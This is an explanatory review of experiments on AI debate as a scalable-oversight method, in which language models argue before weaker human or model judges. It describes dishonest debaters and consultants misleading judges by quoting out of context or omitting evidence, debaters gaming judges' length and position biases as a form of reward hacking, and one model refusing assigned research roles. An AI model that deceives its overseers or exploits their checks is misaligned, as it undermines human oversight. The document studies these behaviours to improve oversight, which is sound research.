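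The check stops a debater from inventing a passage, but not from quoting a real one out of context. One debate was about Teena's role in the first two chapters of a story. The correct answer was that she joins her friend Eddie on a hike to look for uranium, and the wrong answer was that he teaches her about isotopes on the hike. The dishonest debater quoted a long explanation of atoms that Eddie does give in the story. The honest debater replied that the conversation takes place at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is.

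Model judges did not at first properly use the labels showing whether quotations were verified. The researchers relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified in finished debates, which should have made that side less convincing. With the early instructions, the judge was about as accurate whichever side they relabelled. After they rewrote the instructions, accuracy fell when the honest side lost its verified labels and rose when the dishonest side did.

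### Making debaters more persuasive without an answer key

Khan and colleagues did not train their debaters to win. They mostly used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several versions of an argument and the program keeps one. For N = 16, it works like this:

1. The debater writes 16 versions of its next statement.
2. A second model, which can't see the story, reads each one next to a stock reply that says only that the opponent's answer is wrong.
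3. This model estimates how likely the debater's answer is to be correct.
4. The version with the highest estimate goes into the debate.

For one question, a debater had to show that a narrator did not regard a con man named Gorb as a hero. One version of the argument quoted the narrator's curt dismissal, "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." Another quoted him admitting he could appreciate Gorb's cleverness. The second model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% after the first version and about 95% after the other, so the program would keep the first, without needing to know which answer was correct.

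In the alternative method, a model that had read the story criticised a draft and the debater revised it. This also helped, but less than best-of-N, whose gains levelled off at about 16 versions for GPT-4 Turbo.

To measure persuasiveness, the researchers ran a tournament in which each of the 20 debaters met four others on 291 questions. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping answers the second time so that neither gained from getting the easier side. The researchers used the win rates to give each debater an Elo rating, as in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ in a share 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)) of their debates. GPT-4 Turbo with 16 versions had a rating of 141 and Claude 2.1 with one version had 0 by definition, so GPT-4 Turbo should win about 69% of their debates.

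The rating measures how well a debater convinces the judge. Calculating it requires no answer key, a necessary condition for using the method on questions whose answers nobody knows.

### How often the judges were right

For the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo argued every side, writing 16 versions of each argument. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and people as judges on the same 47 questions.

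| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89%, from another study |

Debate gave the model judge about 60% of the improvement that reading the story would have given. The researchers who built QuALITY measured the 89% for people who could read the story, using all of its hard questions. Khan and colleagues expect readers to score higher on the questions they selected, since they kept only those that all careful readers had answered correctly. The 88% therefore doesn't mean that debate was as good as reading.

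The researchers hired 30 fluent English speakers as judges through Pareto, a company that supplies paid workers, at $35 an hour. They trained them for a week on easier questions with feedback and tested them for another week without feedback. They kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and wrote the best explanations for their verdicts. They did not use the correct answers to choose judges, because people overseeing a more capable system would not have them. They later found that ranking the judges by accuracy would have given a similar order. The 88% figure is therefore for trained and selected judges.

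The final test collected 953 judgments over four weeks. Judges were wrong after 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Debate's advantage was clear in the static version (p = 0.001) and borderline in the interactive one (p = 0.048). The test had many more judgments than the New York group's, but they covered only 47 questions. Seven smaller trials, with 2,362 judgments on other questions, give more reason to trust the result. The researchers changed the debaters, instructions and word limits between trials, yet judges' accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92%, and debate beat consultancy in every trial that compared them.

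The unaided human baseline is less secure because it comes from 480 judgments on 24 questions that were not among the 47. Part of the 28-point difference between 60% and 88% may therefore reflect a difference in question difficulty, though this is unlikely to account for most of it.

Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. This is surprising because the New York researchers thought that letting judges ask questions was one reason their third experiment succeeded. On a larger set of 400 questions with model judges, interaction made debate slightly worse. A debater who has to rebut an opponent may already cover most of what a judge would ask.

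People also judged their own reliability better after debates than after consultancies, with lower Brier scores (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome). In static debates, judges were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. They were slightly too cautious, unlike the New York judges, who had been too confident. This may be partly because the UCL team had them complete a calibration exercise and limited their probabilities to between 5% and 95%. The model judge was overconfident under every method.

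Accuracy in debates rose further, from 88% to between 95% and 98%, when the researchers combined several people's verdicts on a question, weighting each by the judge's confidence. Each person had read a different debate on that question, so pooling may have corrected for careless judging, weak arguments or both.

### Where the debates went wrong

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and explanations for all 161 wrong verdicts. One verdict could have several causes.

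| Cause | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 74% | not applicable |
| The honest side chose its quotations badly | 13% | 67% |
| The honest side did not answer its opponent properly | not applicable | 26% |
| Quotations could hardly show that the correct answer was right | 5% | 26% |
| The judge misread something or overlooked evidence | 11% | 25% |
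| The judge trusted a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | not applicable |

As in New York, consultants mostly fooled judges by leaving out damaging passages. Debates failed mostly because the honest model overlooked a decisive quotation or repeated one it had already used. The researchers conclude that the debaters' skill limited accuracy, and that better debaters should raise it further. That would happen only if the honest side gains more from extra skill than the dishonest side does.

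### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues gave every debater in the tournament two further ratings, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong one. Nearly all the debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with greater overall skill.

Then they set each debater against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge's accuracy was the share of these debates that the honest copy won. Accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, which means extra skill helped the honest copy more than the dishonest one. The trend held with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as judges, although the weaker judges were less accurate throughout.

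Consultancy showed the opposite trend, with accuracy falling as consultants became better at convincing the judge. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so sampling many arguments had more room to improve the case for wrong answers. No opponent was there to object to the improved arguments, and the judge could not discount them because consultants with right and wrong answers looked increasingly alike.

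The evidence from people is thinner. In one more trial, with 519 judgments, two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with four versions (rating 79) and GPT-3.5 with 16 (rating −60), argued before human judges. The judges were about equally accurate with both, despite the 139-point gap, but much more accurate with GPT-4 Turbo, which was rated only 62 points above Claude. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models find different things persuasive. The results from three debaters, tested on different sets of questions, support the general direction of the trend for human judges but don't establish its shape.

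The stronger debaters quoted more of the story, used longer quotations and made up fewer of them, and judges had instructions to value this. The tournament may therefore have ranked the models' persuasiveness largely by how well they found relevant evidence in a long text, which is a more harmless skill than "persuasiveness" suggests.

### Why the trend matters for training

When nobody knows the answer to a question, developers can only reward a system for what the judge prefers. The UCL result suggests that this is safer in a debate than with a single adviser. If judges reach more accurate verdicts as debaters get better at winning, developers could improve accuracy by rewarding winning. Rewarding a single adviser in this way, which is closer to RLHF, would make it better at deceiving the judge.

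Best-of-16 is a mild form of that pressure because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and only selects among arguments the model would have produced anyway. Training can teach a model arguments it would almost never have written, including ones that exploit the judge. Khan and colleagues call their result weak evidence that debate reveals the truth when debaters argue as well as possible.

The researchers' difficulties with model judges show how a debater might exploit a judge. When they asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, those who wrote more got higher ratings, and judges favoured longer arguments even when they were of lower quality. Some judges also preferred whichever answer came first, or believed quotations they had been told to distrust. The researchers imposed the strict word limit and had every debate judged twice, with the answers swapped. Without those measures, a debater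 in training could have raised its win rate by writing more, which is a simple form of reward hacking, and researchers cannot be sure of finding all such weaknesses in advance.

Accuracy also depended on which model picked among the 16 versions. When the untuned base GPT-4 picked the arguments and GPT-4 Turbo judged them, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the number of versions. The researchers attribute this to the two models preferring different arguments.

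In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), mainly at the University of Groningen and the French research institute Inria, compared rewarding debaters for persuasion with rewarding them for truth. They used QuALITY questions, hid the story from the judge, and improved the debaters' instructions rather than the models. They began with 35 instructions in seven families, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, debaters using these instructions competed, the lower-rated half of each family was discarded, and a model wrote variations on the rest.

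In one version of the experiment, an instruction's rating rose when it won debates. In the other, two instructions formed a team whose rating rose when the judge found the correct answer, so this version needed an answer key. Everything else stayed the same. On new questions, instructions selected for persuasion scored as well as those selected for truth, or better, and the drop in their scores from training questions to new ones was up to 13.94% smaller. Reedi and colleagues argue that selecting for truth encourages a debater to memorise answers, while convincing a sceptical judge requires reasons that also work on other questions.

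In one run, with a small model and ten questions, persuasiveness and judge accuracy had a correlation of 0.892. That figure is less impressive than it looks because it covers all seven families of instructions, including one that the program kept bad on purpose by removing its best performers. Including deliberately poor debaters will strengthen almost any correlation between skill and accuracy. In another run, instructions in the "deception" family overtook those in the "rationality" family in the last two generations. The study supports the UCL trend on the same dataset, but it also gives a reason to examine what kind of persuasion wins after longer selection.

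### How much the hidden text and the quotations explain

In these experiments, the honest debater has two advantages that it may lack elsewhere. It can quote evidence from a text, and a program verifies that the quotations are real. Khan and colleagues tested the second advantage with GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge. Judges were least accurate when debaters could argue but not use the quotation system, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. They were more accurate when they saw both quotations and arguments, and most accurate when they saw only quotations.

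Adding the debaters' own arguments to checked quotations made the model judge perform worse. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read and real use of language models involves them. The finding matches the first New York experiments, in which people who had the writers' quotations gained nothing from the writers' arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during the trials, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

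Model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and weaker judges got noticeably worse after that. A one-round debate is the same as double consultancy, because neither debater has seen the other's statement. Model judges therefore seem to benefit mostly from seeing evidence chosen by two opposed sides, and little from the rebuttals. The team had no such comparison for people, who may differ. None of the people surveyed said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% wanted more than three rounds.

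Khan and colleagues write that without checked quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not detect it. They expect useful debates in other fields to need other kinds of verifiable evidence, such as simulations for mathematics or experimental data for physics. Such evidence exists for many questions, but they acknowledge that it is harder to imagine for a forecast, or for knowledge a model has absorbed in training and can't trace to a source.

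The experiment depended on hiding the story from the judge. Before settling on QuALITY, the team had GPT-4 debate questions from ten standard tests in front of a GPT-4 judge that had all the same information. On nine of them, debate did worse than the best method of asking GPT-4 directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Claude 2, a weaker judge, also did no better on general knowledge questions when given GPT-4's debates about them. The researchers attributed the results partly to the judge's poor ability to weigh arguments, and thought the idea worth trying again with better models.

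Another obstacle was that models often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer, especially on mathematical or factual questions. Conceding raises accuracy because the judge can see which side gave up, but it leaves untested whether debate would work against a committed liar. The researchers therefore used win rate, not judge accuracy, to improve their debaters. When they gave the dishonest side separate advice on how to deceive, accuracy rose, usually because the model admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

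The team chose QuALITY because its stories contain enough real passages to make a wrong answer plausible, so models conceded less. That is a sound reason, but it means the headline results come from a setting where the team had found that debate worked. RLHF had also made all the debaters inclined towards honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear how debate would fare with models that are trying to deceive. The experiments also used only questions whose answers careful readers agree on, which adds to the honest side's advantage.

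### A small outside replication

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming repeated part of the experiment as a project for a course on AI alignment. Fleming ran the UCL team's published code with GPT-4 Turbo in every role, including the judge. The run used 40 questions and only one version of each argument, so there was no selection for more persuasive arguments. It took about four hours and cost about $60.

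Fleming reports each result's standard error, the usual size of the chance variation. With 40 questions, these errors range from 2 to 8 percentage points.

| What the judge had | Correct verdicts out of 40 | Accuracy and standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 16 | 40% ± 8 |
| Consultant defending the wrong answer | 13 | 32.5% ± 7 |
| Consultant defending the correct answer | 39 | 97.5% ± 2 |
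| Debate | 33 | 82.5% ± 6 |
| Interactive debate | 30 | 75% ± 7 |
| The whole story | 34 | 85% ± 6 |

Debate scored 42.5 points higher than the unaided judge, far more than chance would explain. Its advantage over consultancy is less certain. Fleming gives the average for the two kinds of consultancy as 57.5%, but the table's figures add up to 52 correct verdicts out of 80, or 65%. That puts debate 17.5 points ahead, with a standard error of about 7, so the true advantage could be from about 3 to 32 points. Interactive debate scored 7.5 points below ordinary debate, well within the margin of error, and Fleming treats the two as not notably different.

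In the consultancy rows, this judge usually believed the consultant, accepting its answer on 39 of 40 questions when the answer was right and on 27 of 40 when it was wrong. A more persuasive consultant could therefore gain at most one more correct verdict but up to 13 more incorrect ones.

The replication confirms that the published code gives a large gain over an unaided judge when someone else runs it. It uses the same dataset, quotation check and judge model, so it can't show whether the gain depends on them. It also can't test the claim about persuasiveness, because its debaters were all equally skilled. Fleming wanted to use a version of Meta's Llama model without fine-tuning, which would have tested whether debate depends on RLHF having made the debaters honest, but had technical problems and ran out of time.

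## Debates where no text is hidden from the judge

In the New York and London experiments, the debaters knew more than the judge because they had read a story that the judge had not. Kenton and colleagues object that this is a poor substitute for superior ability, because a person supervising a more capable system may have all the relevant facts and still be unable to tell which argument is sound.

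To test debate when the debaters are more capable than the judge, researchers have to show the judge all the text and choose a task that the debaters do well and the judge does badly alone. The debaters must also be good at defending wrong answers, because an honest debater's win over an unskilled liar is little evidence that it could beat a skilled one.

### Judges who could not program

The NYU group tried this in 2024 with computer code. Judges with no programming experience each saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the correct output. GPT-4 had written the wrong one to look plausible. The judges could search the web to check the models' claims. David Rein, who describes the project in *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem*, thought that high accuracy from such judges could be decent evidence that human experts can supervise AI systems that understand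 things no person does.

The group also used consultancy to check whether the experiment was valid. If the models could exploit a judge's ignorance of programming, a consultant defending a wrong output would often fool the judge, and accuracy would be low.

Five people who had already judged debates for the UCL study took part in two pilots. In each pilot, each person judged two debates and two consultancies.

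| | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Easy (from the HumanEval dataset) | Harder (from the APPS dataset) |
| Model that argued | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Correct verdicts, debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts, consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Judges' average probability for the correct answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Judges' average probability for the correct answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |

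In the first pilot, no consultant fooled a judge. One function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I". For the input "Hello world" the correct answer was 0, but the consultant had to defend 1. When the judge asked for evidence, the consultant replied that the function's "abstract logic" treats the input as meeting the condition, and the judge concluded that the consultant had no case. In a debate about counting palindromes, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. GPT-4 Turbo also stayed vague about what the code did, even after the researchers told it to be concrete.

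Both wrong verdicts after debates in that pilot were about the same function. It appears to convert a number to another base, but the published version subtracts the base instead of dividing by it. Given 8 and base 3, it returns 222, while a true conversion gives 22.

The researchers then switched to harder questions and to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. They removed those instructions, but on the easy questions the model still often refused or began arguing for the correct answer. It cooperated more on the harder questions, where the model defending the correct answer also made many more mistakes. The researchers gave each model a step-by-step record of the program's run, altered for the dishonest model to fit the wrong answer. This helped only slightly, and one consultant told a judge that 14 is less than 5.

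Judges hardly used the search engine, and several times they searched only for a variable's name, which means nothing outside that program. Rein found this especially discouraging, because a liar whose claims nobody checks could invent false but consistent rules for how Python works.

The group stopped the project mainly because it could not get the models to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions, and because both sides made too many mistakes on hard ones. Rein doesn't count the pilots as a negative result for debate, since the high accuracy in consultancy shows that the dishonest models were not persuasive enough for a valid test. That is fair, because debate can't protect judges from lies they don't believe, and a difference of one or two verdicts out of ten is too small to mean much. The averages for the second pilot also imply that only two of its ten consultants were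 defending a wrong answer.

Rein concluded that this kind of research needs models that researchers have deliberately made persuasive when dishonest. He thought AI companies were better placed to provide them, because they may have versions of their models that have not been trained against lying.

### Google DeepMind's nine tasks

Google DeepMind used weaker language models as judges instead of people, which made a much larger test possible. Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and about 5 million model calls. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, as in the QuALITY debates. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. In one question, for example, the judge chooses which of two short programs correctly calculates how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if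 she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The ninth task combined images and text, and also hid nothing from the judge.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Each debate had three rounds, and the program chose each statement from four versions. Consultancy ran twice on each question, with the consultant defending the correct answer once and the wrong answer once.

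Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. Against the same judge answering alone, the results were mixed.

| Judge | Debate compared with the unaided judge, article hidden | Debate compared with the unaided judge, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
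| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image task, and its accuracy with debate did not differ significantly from its unaided baseline. Even on the tasks with a hidden article, every judge was most accurate when it read the article itself.

Kenton and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges. Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability. With the two judges in between, debate helped slightly or not at all. The one positive result is weak, since a p-value of 0.037 is easy to get by chance when comparing several judges on several kinds of task. Debate may have had less room to help, though, because Kenton's team picked each wrong answer at random from the dataset's options, while the UCL team had chosen the one that readers found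 most tempting. A random wrong answer is probably easier to rule out without a debate.

The researchers suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly and leaves them unfamiliar with judging debates, so they suggest training models to judge. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not help and sometimes made them worse, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better arguments from the debaters.

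Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did using one version of each statement instead of choosing the best of four. Kenton and colleagues call both findings mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. Choosing the best of several arguments is a stand-in for training, and debaters are expected to expose their opponents' errors in later rounds.

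They also repeated the UCL test of whether more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts, and found that they did when an article was hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, the five debaters they compared differed less in persuasiveness and in the accuracy they produced. The advantage of defending the truth grew with a debater's skill only when an article was hidden. This is probably because a judge who can't see the evidence depends on the debaters to find it, so a debater who finds more of it makes a large difference.

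In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael of the NYU group called the results "a little bit disappointing". He concluded that models are not yet good at judging or debating, and that debate may need as much human feedback as companies now put into RLHF.

### Letting the adviser choose its side

In these experiments, consultants and debaters were assigned the answers they defended. This seems a sensible precaution against a system that may be hiding its aims, because it can't choose which answer to promote. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argued instead for letting the system choose its answer and training it to make the answer and its justification as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to argue for, a system trained this way would choose the truth to win approval, whatever its aims.

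Khan, who led the UCL study, objected that a judge without expertise can't tell truth from lies in consultancy. He could write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept either. In a debate the judge sees both and can compare them. The strength of this objection depends on how often a false answer is as easy to defend as the true one when nobody replies, which probably varies by task.

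Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and added open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. The model's preferred answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected right ones somewhat more often.

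Judges were no more accurate overall with open debate than with open consultancy. They were more accurate with consultancy on the tasks with a hidden article. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

Suppose an adviser answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always agrees is right 84 times and approves 16 wrong answers. If an opponent's objections lead a second judge to reject 8 of those wrong answers and 10 of the correct ones, that judge is right 82 times but approves only 8 wrong answers. If the verdicts serve as a training reward, the second judge may be preferable despite the lower accuracy, because those verdicts reinforce half as many errors.

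These results describe an adviser that defends what it believes. Kenton and colleagues reused existing conversations, keeping only those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The models never chose an answer because it would be easier to argue convincingly, so the study doesn't test Roger's claim that a system trained to convince would end up choosing the truth.

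### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, reported mostly negative results from debates about coding problems and visual puzzles. The models wrote their own solutions and chose their own positions, and the judge could rule that both were wrong. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and more accurate in one. Showing the judge only the solutions, without arguments, worked about as well as either method, or better.

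Debate hurt the judge's accuracy most when both solutions were wrong. On coding problems with GPT-5-mini as debaters and GPT-5-nano as judge, the judge was right in 62% of these cases after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think two confident debaters answering each other's objections led the judge to assume one of them must be right.

Three months later, the results were better, with harder problems, a different format and, in most cases, more capable models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. Each trial went as follows:

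1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. A copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees and why.
3. The two exchange two rounds of statements.
4. A weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct.

In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. This is open consultancy, since nobody had to argue for an answer they thought was wrong.

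The researchers report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38. In June, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in accuracy, debate over consultancy |
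|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 10.8 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 10.9 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 7.6 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.3 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.6 points |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 2.5 points |
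| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 5.0 points |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.5 points |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, but the maths gains depend on the baseline. All three maths judges did worse with the consultant's speeches than with the solution alone. Measured against the solution alone, debate's gain disappears for gpt-oss and shrinks from about 16 points of macro-F1 to 5 for the larger Qwen pair. The three large gains on puzzles and code hold against both baselines, although the code gain over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7 when the researchers gave the judge a simpler instruction.

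Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the error. In one example, a program had to build a tree with *n* points so that its subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program rejected only totals smaller than *n*. Working alone, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which is 5 for three points, so the program would wrongly accept a total of 3. The judge checked this and changed its verdict.

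Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check what the critic says. Debate failed in two of their first five pairings. In both, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge did less checking in debate than in consultancy. For gpt-oss on code, the judge did its own checking in 82% of correct verdicts in consultancy but 31% in debate. In the three successful pairings, the share was at least 88% with either method.

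Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one of the failures in *When does debate help a weak judge?* A program gave the wrong result for an input of 0, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrote in it that the program handled 0 as a special case, which it did not, and rejected the objection.

The two conditions fit the data, but the researchers worked them out from five pairings in which both held or both failed, so it is unclear which matters more. The judge's checking may also be less independent than it looks. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it caught) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better judgement, with the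 judge approving whatever the critic says. Part of the drop in recall may be because critics make more mistakes on harder problems.

If so, a developer could get nearly the same result by asking the critic and skipping the judge. The judge is meant for cases where the critic can't be trusted, and these experiments had no dishonest critics. Julian Michael objected in a comment that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, and that the method seemed to him an elaborate way of grading answers. He thought research on scalable oversight has to test the adversarial case. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it rewards judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. The researchers replied with the accuracy figures in the table, which are smaller but significant in the same five rows, and said they hoped to train models in both kinds of debate.

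The exchange between proposer and critic added almost nothing. In the first five pairings, a judge who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of the cases where debate helped. Kenton and colleagues had also found that one round worked as well as three. All these experiments used model judges and debaters that hadn't been trained to debate, so rebuttals might still be useful for people or in training.

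### Debaters who may change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Chicago, tested a cooperative alternative to debate. They used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. Over up to five turns, each model identified the point on which the disagreement depended, stated its confidence, and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The models stopped when they agreed. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then read the conversation and answered the question. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to keep defending its original answer.

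| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and answer options only | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from both models (double consultancy) | 57.0% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| The more accurate of the two models, answering alone | 64.6% |

Accuracy was 30 points higher with debate than for the unaided judge, partly because the unaided judge had to choose among all the options, while a debate offered only two, one of which was right. Guessing between those two would score 50%, so on average the judges learned nothing from the debates about which model to believe. They did better when given two separate arguments.

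Cooperation beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, dataset and models, although the advantage disappeared with stronger judges. On average, cooperation was still slightly less accurate than the better model alone. The judge also had little influence on the outcome, because the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The accuracy was therefore mostly that of the two models working together, and wrong answers they agreed on usually went unchallenged.

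In 2018, Irving and his co-authors warned that cooperative debaters rewarded for seeming honest could settle on the same false story. Jiang and colleagues assume that their models are generally reliable, and claim that debate and their method are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. This claim is doubtful in principle, because a debater, unlike a cooperating partner, gains by exposing a lie. The debates in this study can't settle the question, since each model defended an answer it had chosen itself and neither was trying to deceive the judge.

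## Models trained to win debates

The 2018 proposal was about debaters trained against each other, but most later experiments used models without this training. These experiments leave open whether rewarding a model for winning makes it better at arguing or better at fooling its judge.

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Anthropic and NYU trained debaters to defend assigned answers. Training could change only how well the debaters argued, so the researchers measured the judge's accuracy. In several studies from 2026, the model chooses its own answer. Debate is meant to make the model's answers correct more often, and researchers can also measure that in these studies.

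### Anthropic's trial with Claude 2

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes how Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate questions about stories in the QuALITY dataset before a judge that could not see the story. Each debater made one statement without seeing the other's, because Anthropic's models had failed to engage with their opponents in earlier attempts. Training rewarded the argument for the answer the judge preferred and penalised the other argument by the same amount, which was larger when the judge's preference was stronger.

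The judge, also a version of Claude 2, was trained at the same time on the correct answers to the training questions. On 500 other questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions but without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. Reading the arguments therefore added about 6 percentage points to accuracy at the start of training and nearly 11 at the end.

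That improvement came from training the judge. The accuracy figures average over debaters of every strength, and Radhakrishnan found no strong link between how persuasive the debaters were and how often the judge was right, and suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough. The result also depended on an answer key for the judge, which would not exist for the questions debate is meant for. Anthropic planned to train a judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then see whether debaters training on a new task would still lead it to the right answers.

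### Self-play at New York University

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael tried again at NYU with a judge that stayed fixed while the debaters trained. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they used an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, small enough for a university to train. They first trained it to imitate transcripts from the human debates at NYU and the GPT-4 Turbo debates from the UCL study. It then debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories over two rounds, with both sides writing at the same time.

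The judge was GPT-4 Turbo. Before fine-tuning, it was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on human verdicts in 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the NYU and UCL studies.

The self-play training worked as follows:

1. The program picks one side of a debate as the target.
2. In the first round, the target writes two versions of its statement, so the debate splits in two.
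3. In each half, the target writes two versions of its second statement, which makes four finished debates.
4. The judge reads each debate and says how confident it is in the target's answer.
5. A second statement's score is the confidence in the one debate that contains it. A first statement's score is the average over the two debates that contain it.

Suppose the judge's confidence is 90% and 70% in the debates that began with one opening, and 50% and 30% in those that began with the other. Each opening's score is the average, so they score 80% and 40%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, would use only the fact that the first opening scored higher. Arnesen and his co-authors changed it to use the size of the difference as well. If *d* is the difference between the scores, the model learns to prefer the higher-scoring statement with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−7*d*)).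 The difference of 0.4 in this example gives 94%, and a difference of 0.05 would give 59%.

On 433 new questions, the fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained debater argued than when two copies of the imitator did (p < 10⁻⁶). The self-play training had rewarded only winning. The judge accepted the answers of consultants trained in the same way 50% of the time, up from 36%, but did not become more accurate.

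The researchers compared debate with single, double and ensembled consultancy to see where its advantage came from. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses an adviser for each answer separately. Averaging the two verdicts corrects for a judge that tends to believe everyone or no one. The researchers also divided the questions by difficulty, calling a question easy if the debater picked the correct answer when allowed to choose a side before self-play. The debater did so 66% of the time.

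| What the judge read | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

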